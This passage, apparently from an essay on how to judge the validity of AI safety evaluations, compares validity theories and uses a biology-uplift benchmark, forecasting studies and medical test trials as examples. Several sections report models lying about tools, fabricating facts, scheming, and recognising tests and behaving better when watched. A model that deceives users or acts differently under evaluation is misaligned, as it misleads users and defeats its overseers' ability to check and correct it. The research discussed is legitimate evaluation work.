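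Generalisation goes from 74 on these 100 questions to the score that the model would get on all questions of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify this inference. The model must not have trained on the test questions, the questions must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. The developer can examine the training data for copies of the questions and write a fresh set to see whether the score holds up. It can work out whether 100 questions are enough from the standard error, where *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions:

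standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.74 × 0.26/100) = 0.044

The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors each way, from roughly 65 to 83. Because this range includes scores below the threshold of 70, the developer cannot be confident that the model would reach 70 on the full population of questions. With the same share correct, the developer would need about 460 questions for the whole range to be above 70.

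Extrapolation is the step from answering questions of this kind to helping a novice in practice. It assumes that models that do well on the questions can also coach someone through laboratory work, and that models that do badly can't. The most direct evidence would come from supervised trials in which novices attempt harmless tasks that require similar skills, some with the model's help and some without.

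Evidence from medicine gives reason for caution about this step. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a trial of language models that identify medical conditions. The models were 95% accurate when they received complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients, and to 64% when the information came out over several exchanges. When people used the models and reached their own conclusions, accuracy was 34%, no better than for people without a model. Raman and colleagues attribute about half of the drop to differences in the conversations, which a better benchmark could reproduce, and the other half to what people did with the answers, which no benchmark can observe. They warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere, and someone trying to make a pathogen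 may be more persistent than a volunteer in a medical trial. Still, a similar drop in biology would mean that a score of 74 greatly overstated the help a novice would get.

The decision inference goes from "this model can help novices" to "add the safeguards". It assumes that the safeguards work and that they prevent enough harm to justify the burden on legitimate biologists. As in the algebra case, it also assumes that models below the threshold don't need the safeguards. If a model that scored 40 should have them too, a threshold of 70 is too high. The 100 biology questions don't test any of these assumptions. The developer could test them by hiring experts to try to get past the filters, counting the legitimate researchers the filters block, and estimating how much harm a model just below the threshold could do.

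Strong evidence for one inference doesn't reduce the need for evidence for the others. Shepard advises researchers who are short of time to study the most important claims rather than collect the easiest data to get. For the biology test, that probably means running a small trial with novices before writing another 360 questions. More questions would narrow the range around 74 but wouldn't measure coaching. If the developer can't run a trial, it should limit its conclusion to what the evidence supports, which is the last step in Freiesleben and Zezulka's version of the method. It could report that the model has a good deal of biology knowledge, and use the score only to decide whether to investigate further.

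Freiesleben (2026) objects in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Kane's method gives little guidance on what the construct is. Before the developer can argue from a score of 74 to "the ability to help a novice", somebody has to decide whether that ability includes planning, diagnosing failed experiments, or patience with a confused user. Freiesleben recommends a network of expected relations, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed, and notes that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs usually need one. This is a reason to combine the approaches, as Freiesleben and Zezulka do when they treat Borsboom's account as a theory of what validity is and Kane's as a way to find out whether an inference is valid.

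### Starting from the decision

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for AI safety tests, in which testers identify the decision a test will inform before they build it. Their example is an official who must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. The testers first establish that experts will analyse the results and that the official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction.

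The testers next choose a specific threat, here an attack by an employee of the infrastructure company. An employee who writes software already knows how to program and knows the target, so the testers don't measure help with either, which would make little difference. Moving undetected between computers inside the company's network is much harder, so they measure help with that. They might set the threshold at code that standard security software would probably fail to detect. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during design, because a disagreement then does far less damage than one during the final assessment. They offer this as practitioners' advice and leave experimental validation to future work, so it is still unknown whether tests built this way lead to better decisions.

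In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) focus on one use of dangerous-capability tests, which is to argue that a model is safe because it failed them. They identify three main assumptions behind this argument. The testers must have considered every relevant way the model could cause harm, they must have drawn out its full abilities, and any model capable of the dangerous task must also be able to pass the test.

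The developer needs a different assumption for each reading of the biology score. A low score is reassuring only if a model needs the tested knowledge to help a novice, which would be false if a model with poor recall could find published protocols online and adapt them. A high score is alarming only if that knowledge is roughly enough to help a novice, and the medical trial gives some reason to doubt that. The developer could have good evidence for one reading and almost none for the other.

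Barnett and Thiergart think developers with enough expertise may be able to justify the assumptions when the danger is human misuse. They see no clear way to justify them for AI systems acting on their own, which might find routes to harm that no person has thought of. Forecasts about future models need still more assumptions, including that warning signs will appear early enough for developers to stop. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions, to have independent experts review the justifications, and to halt development if they are inadequate. They would still run tests whose assumptions nobody could justify, because the results can be informative, but they would not accept those results as evidence of safety. They say developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions well, so a strict version of the rule could stop much of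 today's frontier development. Whether that is a reason to adopt the rule or to soften it depends on how much risk a society will accept, which a theory of validity can't determine.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, tries to grade whether evidence is sufficient for a claim about a particular decision that an AI agent makes during a test, such as whether to use a tool, and not about a developer's decision to release the model. The grade depends on whether the testers kept enough records to reconstruct what the agent did, what it had permission to do, and what was visible to the monitoring system. Solozobov's program scores the records on twelve fields and gives a total between 0 and 1. Four sets of existing records that looked alike scored between 0.458 and 0.833. In an invented example, the program's release check blocked the version with basic records,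 which scored 0.542, and passed the version with fuller records, which scored 0.667.

These results are limited because Solozobov ran no new models, and one of the two main demonstrations used records made up for the purpose. In Kane's terms, the grade mostly concerns scoring, because it is based on whether the records support the reported outcome. A developer could build a similar grade for a release decision, with one mark for each inference. Averaging those marks would be dangerous, because an argument with full marks for scoring, generalisation and decision but zero for extrapolation would average 0.75 despite having failed.

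### Designing a test for a decision and changing one

A test can be well designed for a decision without ever changing it. Suppose the developer follows Gekker and colleagues' advice and also writes down its provisional plan before each of ten releases. All ten scores turn out as the staff expected, and the developer keeps all ten plans. Each test could still have been decision-relevant, because a surprising score would have been a good reason to change the plan. But the tests have no demonstrated impact. Until a surprising score arrives, outsiders can't distinguish this developer's record from that of a company whose managers ignore every score.

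A benchmark can also change a decision that its scores might not justify. For example, academics might build one to study how models memorise scientific papers, with no release in mind, and a manager who saw an alarming result might delay a launch.

If validity belongs to a stated use of the score, the developer has to state the proposed use and support the assumptions behind it. This requires less than proving that the evaluation changed deployment decisions, and the developer can do much of it before any score affects a release. Fixing a threshold in advance also makes impact easier to study later, because outsiders can check whether the developer did what it said it would do at that score.

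### Users whom the makers cannot foresee

Many tests have no single use, which makes it difficult to tie their validity to a stated one. The makers of a public biology benchmark can't know whether a developer will use it to choose safeguards, a government to follow a trend, or a journalist to compare companies. Thermometer makers don't list every purpose their product might serve, and it is more useful as a result. If every use needs its own validation, the makers of a general measure could never finish validating it.

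AERA, APA and NCME make test makers responsible for supplying evidence for the uses they intend. Anyone who wants to use the scores differently has to supply evidence for the new use. Raman and colleagues propose a way to divide the responsibility for medical benchmarks. The designer fills in a "BenchmarkCard" with facts about the test, such as who wrote the examples, whether each one contains all the necessary information, and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. The designer doesn't have to guess who will use the benchmark. A hospital or company then compares each answer on the card with its own situation. The card for one benchmark records that physicians wrote the cases, so a company planning a chatbot for patients would see that its users will describe their symptoms differently.

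In Kane's terms, users can share most of the evidence for scoring and generalisation, because the answer key and the number of questions are the same for everyone. The realist is therefore right that a general measure can be valuable before anyone has chosen a purpose for it. Evidence for extrapolation and decision is much harder to share. For example, a government worried about novices who use AI agents with web access learns little from a test that allowed no tools.

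General tests are also usually less precise than narrow ones. A benchmark that covers all of biology may have only a few questions that separate models near any one user's threshold. Many users cannot produce the missing evidence themselves, but they can still make a smaller claim. For example, a journalist who cannot run a trial with novices can accurately report that one model answered more of the biology questions than another.

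## The view that an evaluation must predict what happens after release

On the predictive view, a safety evaluation is valid to the extent that its scores predict a later outcome measured independently of the test. Psychologists call this criterion validity. Under Kane's method, by contrast, people have to judge whether there is good enough evidence that a score holds outside the test.

Supporters of this view argue that people test models before release to find out what will happen afterwards. Everyone can see when a forecast turns out wrong, whereas experts could argue for years about whether 100 questions capture "the ability to help a novice". If the models that people misuse are consistently the ones with high scores, a developer can act on the scores before anyone has explained why they predict misuse. Forecasts also make developers easier to hold to account, because outsiders can compare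 them with what happened.

A realist would object that shoe size predicts children's vocabulary without measuring it. A defender of the predictive view can accept this and reply that a developer choosing safeguards needs the prediction, whatever the test measures. But a correlation lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it. Shoe size does not predict vocabulary among adults. Scores on a history quiz might track biological misuse for years because bigger models do better at everything, then fail to flag a small model trained specially on biology. So even people who care only about prediction have a reason to find out why a test works.

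### Sensitivity, specificity and calibration

Suppose 100 models take the biology test, and 10 of them really could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The test flags every model that scores 70 or more. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous models it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless models it clears. If the test flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models and clears 81 of the 90 harmless ones, both are 90%.

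Half of the 18 models the test flags are harmless. The share of alarms that are false rises as dangerous models become rarer. If only 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the same test would flag 9 of them along with 99 harmless models, so 11 out of 12 alarms would be false. Lowering the threshold from 70 to 60 would catch more dangerous models but also flag more harmless ones. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to burden a harmless one with safeguards.

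Calibration applies to forecasts given as probabilities or rates. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If 10 out of 100 models turned out to be dangerous, someone who had given every model a 10% chance of being dangerous would be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which models need safeguards.

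To calculate any of these figures, researchers need an outcome to compare with the scores. For a dangerous-capability test, they could use uplift in a controlled trial, which they can measure before release. They could also use real-world misuse, which is the outcome people fear, but it depends on how many people attempt it, and those people try to hide it. Developers can also count misbehaviour in the records of ordinary use, though most of it is far less serious than a biological attack. A test might forecast one of these outcomes well and another badly, so a claim of predictive accuracy means little without a named outcome.

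### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest thing to a direct check in biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, working without guidance on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

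The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains.

Other results slightly favored the model group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95% range runs from 0.74, which would mean that the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

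Written tests had suggested a larger effect. Leading models were outscoring experts on questions about laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for the trial because of such scores. Forecasts were also too high. In a companion survey, subject specialists and skilled forecasters expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to complete the core tasks. They overestimated how well novices would do in general, as well as how much the models would help them.

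Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the written test and laboratory results. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In one task, models often recommended the wrong materials. The novices may also have used the models poorly. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, more use might not have helped, since people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

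The null result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, since the 95% range for the ratio between the two groups' completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like theirs would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is strong evidence against the expectation that a quarter of novices with mid-2025 models would complete the core tasks in eight weeks, but it can't refute the claim that models double a small chance of success. Such a doubling could matter a great deal if many people tried.

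The trial also can't establish the sensitivity or specificity of any written test, because it compared people who had several high-scoring models with people who had none. To find out whether scores predict uplift, researchers would need to repeat it with many models, both high-scoring and low-scoring. The trial also left out some of what an attacker would have to do, since the organisers supplied the laboratory and the materials. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because models, tools and people's skill with them keep improving. Every model in the trial is now more than a year old.

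### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Forecasts of how often a model misbehaves are easier to check, but a test usually covers far fewer prompts than the deployment. If a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 100,000, a developer who tries 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of seeing one. Among 100,000 prompts from users, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%, and among a million, at least one is almost certain.

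Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures that don't occur in the test. A model's answers vary, so it might refuse the same prompt 999 times and comply once. Each prompt therefore has some probability *p* of producing the harmful behaviour, even if the model refused it in the test. Jones and colleagues estimate *p* for every prompt in a small set, take the ten highest values and extend the trend to larger sets. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, they assume that −log *p* for the worst prompt shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

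If the worst of 100 prompts has a *p* of 0.0001 and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 0.001, then −log *p* has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9 (using natural logarithms). If it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 5.2 for the worst of 10,000 (a *p* of about 0.006) and 3.9 for the worst of 100,000 (a *p* of about 0.02). A developer whose worst test prompt worked one time in a thousand should therefore expect users who send 100,000 prompts to find one that works about one time in fifty.

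When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about dangerous chemistry and biology were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the numbers of prompts they tried, the figure was 72%. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the prompts rather than the worst ones.

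The "deployment" in these experiments was just a set of prompts at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, and the researchers had the same language model write both. Jones and colleagues didn't examine what happens when users ask different kinds of questions, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt. Their method accounts for the size of a deployment but relies on the test prompts resembling the real ones.

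### Forecasts checked against real conversations

OpenAI has compared forecasts with what happened after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader counted them in real conversations with the new model. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the outcomes. These are some of the results, as rates per 100,000 replies:

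| Misbehaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive because the rate had tripled since the previous model. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the true rate was 21 times the forecast. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that if the simulation had matched the product perfectly,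 their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

The researchers also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. The simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and it was no better overall by the preregistered scoring rule. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, but in only 3 of the 9 where the rate changed less. A developer can't know beforehand which categories will change a lot. The study's best-known result, that the simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, has the same problem because it includes only cases that later turned out to have changed a lot. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation got the direction right 20 times, and a set of deliberately difficult prompts got it right 16 times.

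The outcome wasn't fully independent of the test either, because the same grader labelled both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader can't recognise some form of deception, it will miss that deception both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

Difficult prompts are a very poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content in response to 5.7% of them but in only 0.039% of its replies in ordinary use. *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, OpenAI's safety report on the model, warns that error rates on these prompts don't represent average use. The prompts are still useful for finding out how a model fails under pressure. Under a strict version of the predictive view, they would be invalid, which seems wrong because nobody offered the test as a forecast.

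Outsiders can't see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Ninety-five percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to check a company's claim that it had halved the rate of a particular failure. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, so it contains few situations where those failures could occur.

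### Benchmarks that predict other benchmarks

Two papers from August 2026 examined how well benchmark scores predict results on other tests. Both are relevant to whether better measurement improves prediction, though neither covers safety evaluations.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on four popular common-sense benchmarks and on eight tasks that should require common sense, such as working out what a character wrongly believes or what somebody means by an indirect request. The benchmarks consistently helped to predict results on only two of the tasks, identifying false beliefs and judging whether a series of physical events is plausible. A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on a task by six places on average.

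Gevers and Daelemans also tried repaired versions of the four benchmarks, two with flawed questions removed and two with the questions reworded. The repaired versions predicted no better, even though someone who cares about measurement would recommend such repairs. Scores on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, correlated at 0.88 with scores on the false-belief task. Scores on a reworded version of WinoGrande correlated at only 0.35. This evidence is limited because one of the eight tasks had only 31 items, and all eight are themselves tests rather than events in the world.

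Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that two ways of checking validity can disagree about the same benchmarks. Zhu used scores from a public leaderboard of twelve benchmarks, four of which approximate paid professional work, and asked whether those four measure anything apart from general ability. The structural check tests whether the scores of a group of benchmarks rise and fall together more than general ability would explain. The four did not form such a group under a rule Zhu had set beforehand.

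For the predictive check, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a model's average score or three separate summary scores. For the professional benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation between models and the three summaries explained 81%. So the leaderboard contains some information that a single average misses, even though the professional benchmarks don't form a separate group. But the gain is small, and it reversed when Zhu switched from linear methods to ones based on decision trees. The three summaries also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks.

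Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which check it passed. A developer should be even more cautious, because both checks use only leaderboard scores. Zhu points out that passing them wouldn't show whether a benchmark predicts how well a model does real professional work. Likewise, a new biology benchmark could predict scores on every existing biology benchmark and still provide little evidence about uplift.

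### The same model in different software

People often use a model inside a scaffold that the testers didn't include. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts and sends them to several copies of the model. This scaffold lowered the score by 7.3 points.

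Much of this seems to come from the question format. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, the copies usually didn't receive the answer options. In a separate experiment without map-reduce, Gringras found that changing from multiple-choice to open questions typically moved scores by 5 to 20 points, although part of that may be because the two formats were scored differently. The averages also hid large differences between models. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

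Gringras also estimated how reliably a single combined safety score would distinguish between models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.88, so the score could be nearly useless or quite good. Gringras argues that this uncertainty is itself a reason not to base release decisions on such a score. These benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and needless refusals, and scaffolds may affect dangerous capabilities differently. Still, a developer who tests a bare model and releases it as an agent is predicting the behavior of a product it hasn't tested.

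### Models that recognise a test

A test with the right questions and software can still mispredict a model's behaviour after release if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to separate copies of the same model and asked whether each record came from a test. The copies classified 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. They seemed to recognise most of the tests by obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions.

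These figures show what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but it may not consider the question unprompted. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning a model writes before answering. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of tests for scheming (secretly working against the wishes of developers or users) and in 0.018% of real conversations.

Other models vary widely in how often they write that they are being tested. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* gives 14% for GPT-5 in the company's own alignment tests. Forkast reports that Apollo later found 43% for an unfinished version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. The drop doesn't prove that the newer model notices tests less often, because a model can recognise a test without writing so.

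Some evidence suggests that this recognition affects results. OpenAI said in March 2026 that awareness of being evaluated had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Apollo said it couldn't rule out that GPT-5 behaves better in its tests than after release. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo gave strong evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. The same doubt applies to claims of improvement. After OpenAI trained its o3 model not to scheme, covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but OpenAI cautioned that a growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the result. Those figures therefore don't justify forecasting a thirtyfold drop in real use.

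More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, and simulated conversations already look much like real ones. Agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and services that change. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When they gave that model the original conversation, the code the agent had worked on and examples of past responses, an AI judge mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Without that information, the judge was fooled 11.6% of the time.

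Ordinary work rarely gives a model the chance to do something seriously harmful, such as disabling the system that monitors it. Testers who want to see what a model does with that chance usually have to invent the situation, which makes it easier for the model to recognise it as a test.

### Outcomes too rare to count

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Catastrophes caused by a model would be rarer still, which makes forecasts of them nearly impossible to check. Suppose one forecaster says that each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and another says 0.1%. The chance of twenty releases without a catastrophe is 82% if the first forecaster is right and 98% if the second is, so that record would favour the second by only 1.2 to 1. It would take more than 300 releases without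 a catastrophe to favour the second by 20 to 1.

Developers could instead forecast common failures and hope that the same models also have the worst rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll ranked 11 models by how often they misbehaved in WildChat conversations. The ranking was almost identical to one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour, with a correlation of 0.97. Ordinary misbehaviour may therefore be a sign of more dangerous tendencies. But Petri's overall scores may also depend mostly on ordinary failures, such as making things up, in which case the match would not be evidence about rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right.

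If tests had to show predictive accuracy to count as valid, almost no tests for catastrophic abilities would qualify, however good they were. It is more reasonable to ask developers to forecast things they can observe, such as how many novices will complete a harmless version of the task or how many dangerous requests the filters will block. If a developer keeps getting these forecasts wrong, that is a reason to doubt its judgement about catastrophes. Accurate forecasts are weaker evidence that its judgement is good, because they concern events other than catastrophes.

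### Warnings that prevent the outcome

A correct warning can also prevent the incident that would have confirmed it. Suppose developers test 20 models and flag 10, all of which would cause a serious incident if released without safeguards. Safeguards on those 10 prevent nine of the incidents. One of the 10 models that the test cleared is also dangerous and causes an incident. The test caught 10 of the 11 dangerous models, but someone who looked only at the record would see one incident in each group of 10 and conclude that the test was worthless.

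OpenAI can check the forecasts from its simulations only for models that it releases. If a forecast predicts behavior so bad that the company cancels a release, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. The forecasts that people can check will then come disproportionately from models that looked safe.

Someone who holds the predictive view can respond by forecasting what would happen without safeguards. Researchers can sometimes test such a forecast directly, as Hong and colleagues did by running the models without classifiers in a supervised laboratory. Developers can also count the dangerous requests that their filters block, although they can't tell from a blocked request whether the user would have succeeded. For minor failures, a company could apply a safeguard to a random half of conversations and compare the two halves, but it couldn't responsibly do this with safeguards against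 helping users make pathogens.

If developers ignore an evaluation, its forecasts are easy to check because nobody has acted to prevent the harm it predicts. The more an evaluation changes what developers do, the harder it is to judge its predictive accuracy from what happened after release.

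## The view that an evaluation must change decisions and improve outcomes

On the most demanding view, an evaluation is valid only if it changes what developers do and the change leaves people better off. An accurate score that nobody acts on fails this standard, as does one that leads developers to add a useless safeguard. Supporters take the standard from medicine, where large trials have shown that an accurate test doesn't always help the patients who take it.

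### What doctors ask of a genetic test

Specialists in genetic testing often use the ACCE scheme, named after its four parts: analytic validity, clinical validity, clinical utility, and ethical, legal and social implications. In *A proposal of a new evaluation framework towards implementation of genetic tests*, Pitini, D’Andrea and colleagues (2019) reviewed 29 frameworks for judging such tests and found 13 were based mainly on ACCE.

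Analytic validity is how accurately a laboratory identifies a genetic characteristic, such as a DNA variant. Clinical validity is how well the test detects or predicts a disease. It depends on the evidence linking the gene to the disease, and on the test's sensitivity and specificity. Clinical utility is how using the test affects people's health compared with current practice, so it depends on whether a safe, effective treatment exists. The fourth part covers matters such as consent, privacy and discrimination.

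Suppose a laboratory correctly identifies a variant in 999 of 1,000 samples, and 90% of carriers develop a fatal disease by the age of 60. The test has high analytic and clinical validity. If doctors can do nothing to prevent or treat the disease, the test has almost no clinical utility. A carrier might still want the result before deciding whether to have children. Pitini and colleagues call this benefit personal utility and assess it separately from clinical utility.

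For the biology test, analytic validity would mean the software marks answers correctly and repeated runs give similar scores. Clinical validity would mean high-scoring models really can coach novices. To show clinical utility, the developer would need evidence that using the test prevents more harm than not using it, after accounting for the burden on legitimate biologists. The ethical questions would include whether publishing the 100 questions might help somebody make a pathogen.

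Even in medicine, people disagree about what clinical utility includes. Pitini and colleagues surveyed Italian experts in the field, and 91% gave clinical utility the highest rating for importance, but the comments included a complaint that nobody agrees which outcomes count. Only five of the 29 frameworks gave criteria for turning the evidence into a decision about whether to use a test. A developer that promised to meet medicine's standard would therefore still have to say which outcomes it meant to improve.

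### Six levels between a scan and its benefits

In 1991, Dennis Fryback and John Thornbury set out six levels for evaluating medical imaging, from the image itself to its benefits. The last column shows how their levels apply to the biology test.

| Level | Question about a scan | Question about the biology test |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | Is the image sharp enough to read? | Do repeated runs give similar scores? |
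| Diagnostic accuracy | Do readings match the patients' diseases? | Can high-scoring models really coach novices? |
| Diagnostic thinking | Does the scan change the doctor's opinion? | Does the score change how dangerous staff think the model is? |
| Treatment | Does the doctor change the treatment plan? | Does the developer change the release or the safeguards? |
| Patient outcome | Do patients live longer or feel better? | Do fewer people come to harm? |
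| Benefit to society | Is the gain worth what society pays for it? | Is the gain worth the cost of testing and safeguards? |

A test usually has to succeed at the earlier levels to succeed at the later ones, but success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A scan might convince a doctor that a patient has a tumour without changing the treatment, because the surgeon had already scheduled an operation. Similarly, a score of 74 might raise the staff's estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous from 40% to 80%, while the developer uses the same safeguards it had already planned.

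Researchers can study how a scan changes doctors' opinions and treatment plans by asking them to write down both before and after they see it. A developer could easily do the same before and after seeing the evaluation results for each release. Patient outcomes are much harder to study, because researchers have to compare patients whose doctors used the scan with similar patients whose doctors didn't. The most demanding view of AI evaluation requires evidence about both deployment decisions and outcomes.

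### Valid, but not yet worth using

Doctors ask for evidence of utility before they adopt a test, but they will call it clinically valid without that evidence. *Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* (Masucci, Cesano and colleagues, 2016) defines clinical validation as showing that results correlate with the clinical outcome of interest, and separately defines clinical utility as the ability to improve outcomes significantly. In ACCE, too, only the first two parts have "validity" in their names.

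A test can be clinically valid even if it is never shown to help patients. But Masucci and colleagues use "validation" for the whole process of preparing a test for clinical use, including the trials that establish its utility. In that sense, someone could say that doctors haven't finished validating a test until they know it helps patients.

Specialists in educational testing would describe some of these cases differently. The panel in Shepard's account concluded that no IQ test could be valid for placing children in special classes that didn't help them. By that reasoning, the genetic test for an untreatable disease isn't valid for choosing a treatment, whereas a doctor would call it valid but say it has no clinical utility. The specialist and the doctor would probably give the patient the same advice. Medical practice supports the reliance claim, that people shouldn't rely on a test before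 someone has shown that it helps. It doesn't support the definitional claim, that an AI evaluation is invalid until it changes decisions, because medicine requires evidence of benefit for adopting a test, not for calling it valid.

### A blood test that brought chemotherapy forward

CA-125 is a protein whose level in the blood often rises when ovarian cancer returns. *Role of tumour markers in monitoring epithelial ovarian cancer* (Meyer and Rustin, 2000) describes a study of 255 patients in which a level twice the upper limit of normal had a sensitivity of 85.9% and a specificity of 91.3% for progression. When doctors confirmed the rise with a second sample, the false-positive rate fell to 2%, and the test typically detected progression 63 days before the usual clinical signs.

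Patients seemed likely to benefit from this warning, because those who are fitter and have smaller tumours respond better to chemotherapy. Some doctors treated women as soon as their CA-125 rose, some waited for symptoms, and others didn't measure it at all. Meyer and Rustin wrote that CA-125 had a "well-defined and validated role" in managing ovarian cancer, but in the same article they advised against routinely monitoring it in women who had finished treatment until a trial had shown whether monitoring helped.

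*Early versus delayed treatment of relapsed ovarian cancer* (Rustin, van der Burg and colleagues, 2010) reported the results of that trial, which enrolled 1,442 women who were in complete remission after chemotherapy and had normal CA-125 levels. Each woman had a blood test every three months, and the results went to the trial's coordinating centres but not to her or her doctors. If her level passed twice the upper limit of normal, the centres randomly assigned her to early or delayed treatment. The centres told the doctors of the 265 women in the early group, and these women started chemotherapy within 28 days. The 264 women in the delayed group continued to have blood tests with hidden results and started treatment only when symptoms or an examination revealed the cancer.

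The test had a large effect on treatment. *CA125 and Ovarian Cancer*, a review of research on the marker, reports that women in the early group started their second course of chemotherapy 4.8 months sooner than women in the delayed group, and their third course 4.6 months sooner. But they didn't live longer. Over a typical follow-up of nearly five years, 186 women in the early group died, compared with 184 in the delayed group. Median survival was 25.7 months with early treatment and 27.1 months with delayed treatment. The ratio of the death rate in the early group to that in the delayed group was 0.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.20, so the result is consistent with early treatment lowering the death rate by up to a fifth or raising it by as much.

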